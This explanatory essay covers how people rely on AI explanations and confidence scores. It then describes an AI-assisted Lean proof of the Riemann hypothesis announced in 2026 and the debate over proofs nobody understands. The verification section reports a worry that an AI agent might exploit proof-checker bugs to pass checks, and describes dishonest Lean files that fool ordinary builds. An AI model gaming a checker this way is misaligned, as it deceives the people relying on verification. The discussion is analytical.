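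The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, which asked people to work out the missing picture in a pattern. The 27 participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five. One likely reason for the difference is that matching a description or a heat map to a pattern of shapes takes more work than checking a verbal argument against a verbal question.

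The kind of task cannot be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions and found no benefit. The quality or detail of the explanations probably mattered too. Bansal and colleagues used explanations from experts that were at most two sentences long. Cohen and colleagues gave these same explanations to one group, which did much worse than the group that read the AI's own explanations.

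Explanations also have uses that these experiments do not measure, such as finding faults in a model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) lists this kind of debugging among the measurable benefits of understanding how a model behaves. A bad explanation may mislead someone who has to accept or reject an answer on the spot, but an engineer can treat it as a clue and test it, for example by changing the data and retraining the model. The four data scientists who questioned the spike at age 38 had found such a clue, and they could easily have traced it to the false ages.

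People can also use explanations to work out how to change a model's prediction, much as a rejected borrower might try to work out how to qualify next year. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), this took participants 8.00 steps on average with a model trained to be easier to explain and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Both models came with explanations, so this is evidence that better explanations help more than worse ones.

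People may also need an explanation to contest a decision. European data-protection law entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An explanation that exposes an error in a borrower's record serves this purpose even if it does not change how often the lender's staff follow the model. The reliance experiments are therefore weak evidence against a duty to explain. Tests of faithfulness matter more here, because an explanation that omits the real reason could lead the borrower to contest the wrong thing.

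### Accuracy records and stated uncertainty

Someone who cannot judge an explanation can still ask how often the model has been right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that laypeople's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed.

An accuracy record shows how often a model is wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong. If the insurance clerks knew only that the model was right about 80% of claims, and could not judge the claims themselves, they would do best to follow it every time. They would then get 80 of the 100 claims right, slightly more than either group in the example, but they would catch none of the model's 20 mistakes.

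Showing how likely each answer is to be right can help people find a model's mistakes. Suppose the claims model's output marks 60 answers as confident, of which 57 are right, and the other 40 as unsure, of which 23 are right. Clerks who rely only on the confident answers will follow 57 of the 80 right answers (71%) and 3 of the 20 wrong ones (15%). That gap of 56 percentage points is about twice the clerks' gap without explanations. But they still have to decide the other 40 claims themselves, and they will get more claims right overall than the model only if they get more than 23 of those right.

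People who can tell that a model's answer is doubtful often lack the knowledge to correct it. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases where the wording of an explanation matched the probability the model gave its answer, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones in these cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them were not experts in the subjects, so they could doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

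Other studies of stated uncertainty also had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence worked as well as adding explanations. In a visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, while those who read its explanations corrected 16.2%, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, the people who saw probabilities had the lowest accuracy of any group.

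Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a program had used the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers did this calculation afterwards using the same people's answers, so the rule needs testing on new answers.

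Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Developers can check this against past cases and correct it, as Bansal and colleagues did before showing anyone their model's confidence. But accuracy records and calibrated probabilities are unreliable for cases unlike those used to calculate them. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, those without a model estimated the price more accurately than those with one. An easy precaution for unusual cases is to have people write down their own answer before they see the model's.

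## A proof that computers have checked and no one has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, but no paper explaining the argument. Anyone could download and check the code, and within a day dozens of people had, although none had read all of it.

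In *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), the science writer Elise Cutts estimates that reading the code at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. Alpöge also had a written draft, but he held it back as unreadable "slop". In his note, he gave its length as over 250,000 pages. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the draft had about 60,000 pages.

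The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at inputs on one line and at a well-understood series of negative even numbers. If this is true, the number of primes up to any limit stays as close as possible to its expected value.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

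### What a proof assistant checks

Alpöge's code is in the language of Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. A complete Lean proof can be very short. This one comes from *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by a blogger called Sonny:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, which claims that both sides come to the same thing once Lean works them out. In Lean, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, and addition follows two rules:

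a + 0 = a

a + (successor of b) = successor of (a + b)

Using the second rule twice turns 2 + 2 into the successor of the successor of 2 + 0. 2 + 0 is 2 by the first rule, so the result is two steps above 2, which is 4. If someone changes the 4 in the statement to 5, the two sides no longer match and Lean rejects the proof.

Longer proofs build on theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking. It tests whether each step follows the rules of logic. This test doesn't depend on why the author took the step, so the kernel can check an argument that nobody understands.

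### What people still have to judge

Someone has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but allow a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed.

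Nobody could prove that statement, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

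People also need to know which axioms (statements accepted without proof) a proof uses. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which would expose this.

The kernel could have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. Programmers found several such bugs in 2026, when AI had become good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

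Sonny made six dishonest files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean's ordinary build accepted all six. Listing the axioms exposed two of them, and a stricter recheck exposed another. The other three used misleading definitions and passed every automatic check, so only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

### What the Lean community found

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's announcement, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement, which answers four questions Buzzard had posed eight days before the announcement.

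| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. |
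| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the raw proof file, which contains no code that could interfere with them. |

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so they could not have shaped it to suit Claude's argument.

The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked all five of Alpöge's theorems, including the generalised version, and published his results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend.

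One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the Riemann proof, so a reader who objects that Claude was checking its own work does not have to rely on con-leche. Anyone who still doubts the result has to suppose that several separate programs went wrong on the same proof, or that experts misread a short and well-studied statement.

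Rerunning an experiment's code repeats any mistake in it, but rerunning a proof checker tests the reasoning itself.

### Making the proof readable

Alpöge had guessed that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it. If its lines are about as long as the original's, a person reading at the pace Cutts assumed could finish it in 16 working days, though understanding it would take much longer.

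People could soon describe the general strategy. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that links each part of the argument to the code, divides the proof into three stages. The first and hardest stage puts an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push those sums past the limit, so there can be none. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left as well.

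Rubinstein's 265-page guide fills in more of the argument, but its 22 November version reduces the crucial limit to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers still have to rely on Lean for that part. Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) recalls in *After the heroes*.

Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems, and Lean's certificate does not cover the guide's prose, which could describe a different argument from the one Lean checked. In September, OpenAI announced an earlier proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published it both in Lean and as an ordinary paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two versions did not correspond, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone who studied the paper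 would not have learned the argument that Lean checked. The paper was an unfaithful explanation of the formal proof, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

### Whether it is a proof

Almost nobody in this debate doubts that the Riemann hypothesis is now known to be true. They disagree about whether Alpöge's code should be called a proof, and about how much certainty is worth without understanding.

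The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible ones, which give people ideas they can share and use. In *After Math* (2026), written about the Navier–Stokes result, they argue that logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could build an enormous one without grasping why the theorem was true, but that with AI a proof can be logical without being intelligible. They hold that a genuine proof must be both, and in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* they apply this standard to Alpöge's code.

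They accept that intelligible arguments can be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician published a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people using AI tools translated it into Lean and found that it contained 293 false statements and depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. For a few days, mathematicians could read Masullo's unreliable proof but not the reliable one that Alpöge had announced.

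De Toffoli and Duede's definition has the awkward consequence that if someone explains Alpöge's code next year, it will become part of a genuine proof without any change to the code. They could reply that the explanation would be the achievement. The dispute is then partly about the word "proof", but what people call a proof also affects who gets jobs and prizes.

One reader of a blog post about the proof gave the classification of finite simple groups as a counterexample. Mathematicians accept its proof, which is more than 10,000 pages long, although no one person understands all of it. The comparison is only partly fair, because human authors understood each part of that proof when they wrote it.

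Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a different worry. A week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians come to know things by trying to refute them. Someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture a third crossing, and failing to do so will convince them. Lean mechanizes this doubting, so a person who reads only its output misses that experience.

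Friedman is right that most people must take the result on trust, since few can run the checks and fewer can judge the checkers. But this trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because if someone broke a necessary step of the proof, the checkers would reject it and people would stop believing it. Trust based on an eminent mathematician's word is seldom so sensitive to mistakes. Even so, warranted trust in a theorem does not give mathematicians ideas for proving other theorems.

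### Who should get the credit

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, foresaw much of this in August. His *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting others to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI greatly speeds up the first two, so he expected verified proofs to pile up faster than people could absorb them.

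Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking it. Lean may be strengthening the incentive to be first. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that authors were using Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in an understandable way.

He also warns that an explanation can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. AI tools often explain trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly. A smooth guide to the Riemann proof could therefore be easy to read but hard to learn from.

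Tao suggested, as a rule of thumb, that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thought Conrad's view belonged to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. He argued that Alpöge was not claiming the traditional kind of credit and had found something everyone could now try to read, and he concluded that the work on RH could now begin.

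What happened the following week supports Calegari on this point, because outsiders could not have mapped or explained the code if Alpöge had kept it to himself. This does not refute Tao's broader view. Tao also wrote that people should regard a proof nobody can explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it, and mathematicians can publish incomplete work if they label it honestly.

Others value certainty for its own sake. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier–Stokes result, quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argued that people who think mathematical truth exists independently of human understanding should welcome AI's ability to confirm truths they find useful. Cutts quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who took the opposite view a year before the Riemann proof. When asked to imagine a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, Ellenberg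 said, "I just don't care that that exists."

Knowing that a result is true can be useful even without knowing why. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's result supplies that guarantee, so a programmer can rely on the test without understanding the proof.

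### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that any map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

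In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see for themselves that it worked. Belief in the four-colour theorem, like belief in an experiment, depended partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly. He argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing what they meant by a proof. He imagined Martians who trusted a brilliant colleague named Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Relying on a computer has the same form, so it needs good evidence that the computer is reliable.

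Later work supplied much of that evidence. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a version of the proof, including its computer calculations, in the proof assistant Coq. This largely answered the worry about programming errors, but people still could not survey the proof.

Alpöge's proof was checked much better from the start than Appel and Haken's, which relied on programs written for that one problem. But people initially understood less of it. Appel and Haken had devised the strategy themselves and used the computer to work through cases, whereas Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". There may be more to learn from the Riemann proof, because it combines ideas from several areas of number theory that mathematicians already study, while a long list of map arrangements may contain no deeper reason for the result.

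### Where the comparison with AI models ends

Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, compares formal proofs with neural networks in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). People use a network to tell cats from dogs without knowing which features it relies on. This comparison may seem to imply that people can trust an unexplained model the way they trust an unexplained proof.

But the Lean community checked Claude's proof, so it did not have to trust Claude. The proof would be just as valid if a dishonest or badly flawed model had written it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous has no similar way to check the answer.

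Lean can check the Riemann proof because the theorem has an exact specification, which covers infinitely many zeros in a few lines. Most of what people want from a model has no such specification. Nobody has formally defined a picture of a cat or helpful advice, so there is no precise statement to prove, and developers have to test the model on examples instead.

Even the office worker's spam filter shows the difference. Only the word "free" can push a message's score above zero, so a message without it always reaches the inbox, however many links it has. Lean could instantly check a proof of this that covers every possible message.

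But the office worker wants the filter to catch spam, and a swindler who avoids the word "free" will get through every time. To prove that the filter catches spam, someone would first have to define spam exactly. The office worker and the concert organiser sorted the same two messages in opposite ways, so they would need different definitions.
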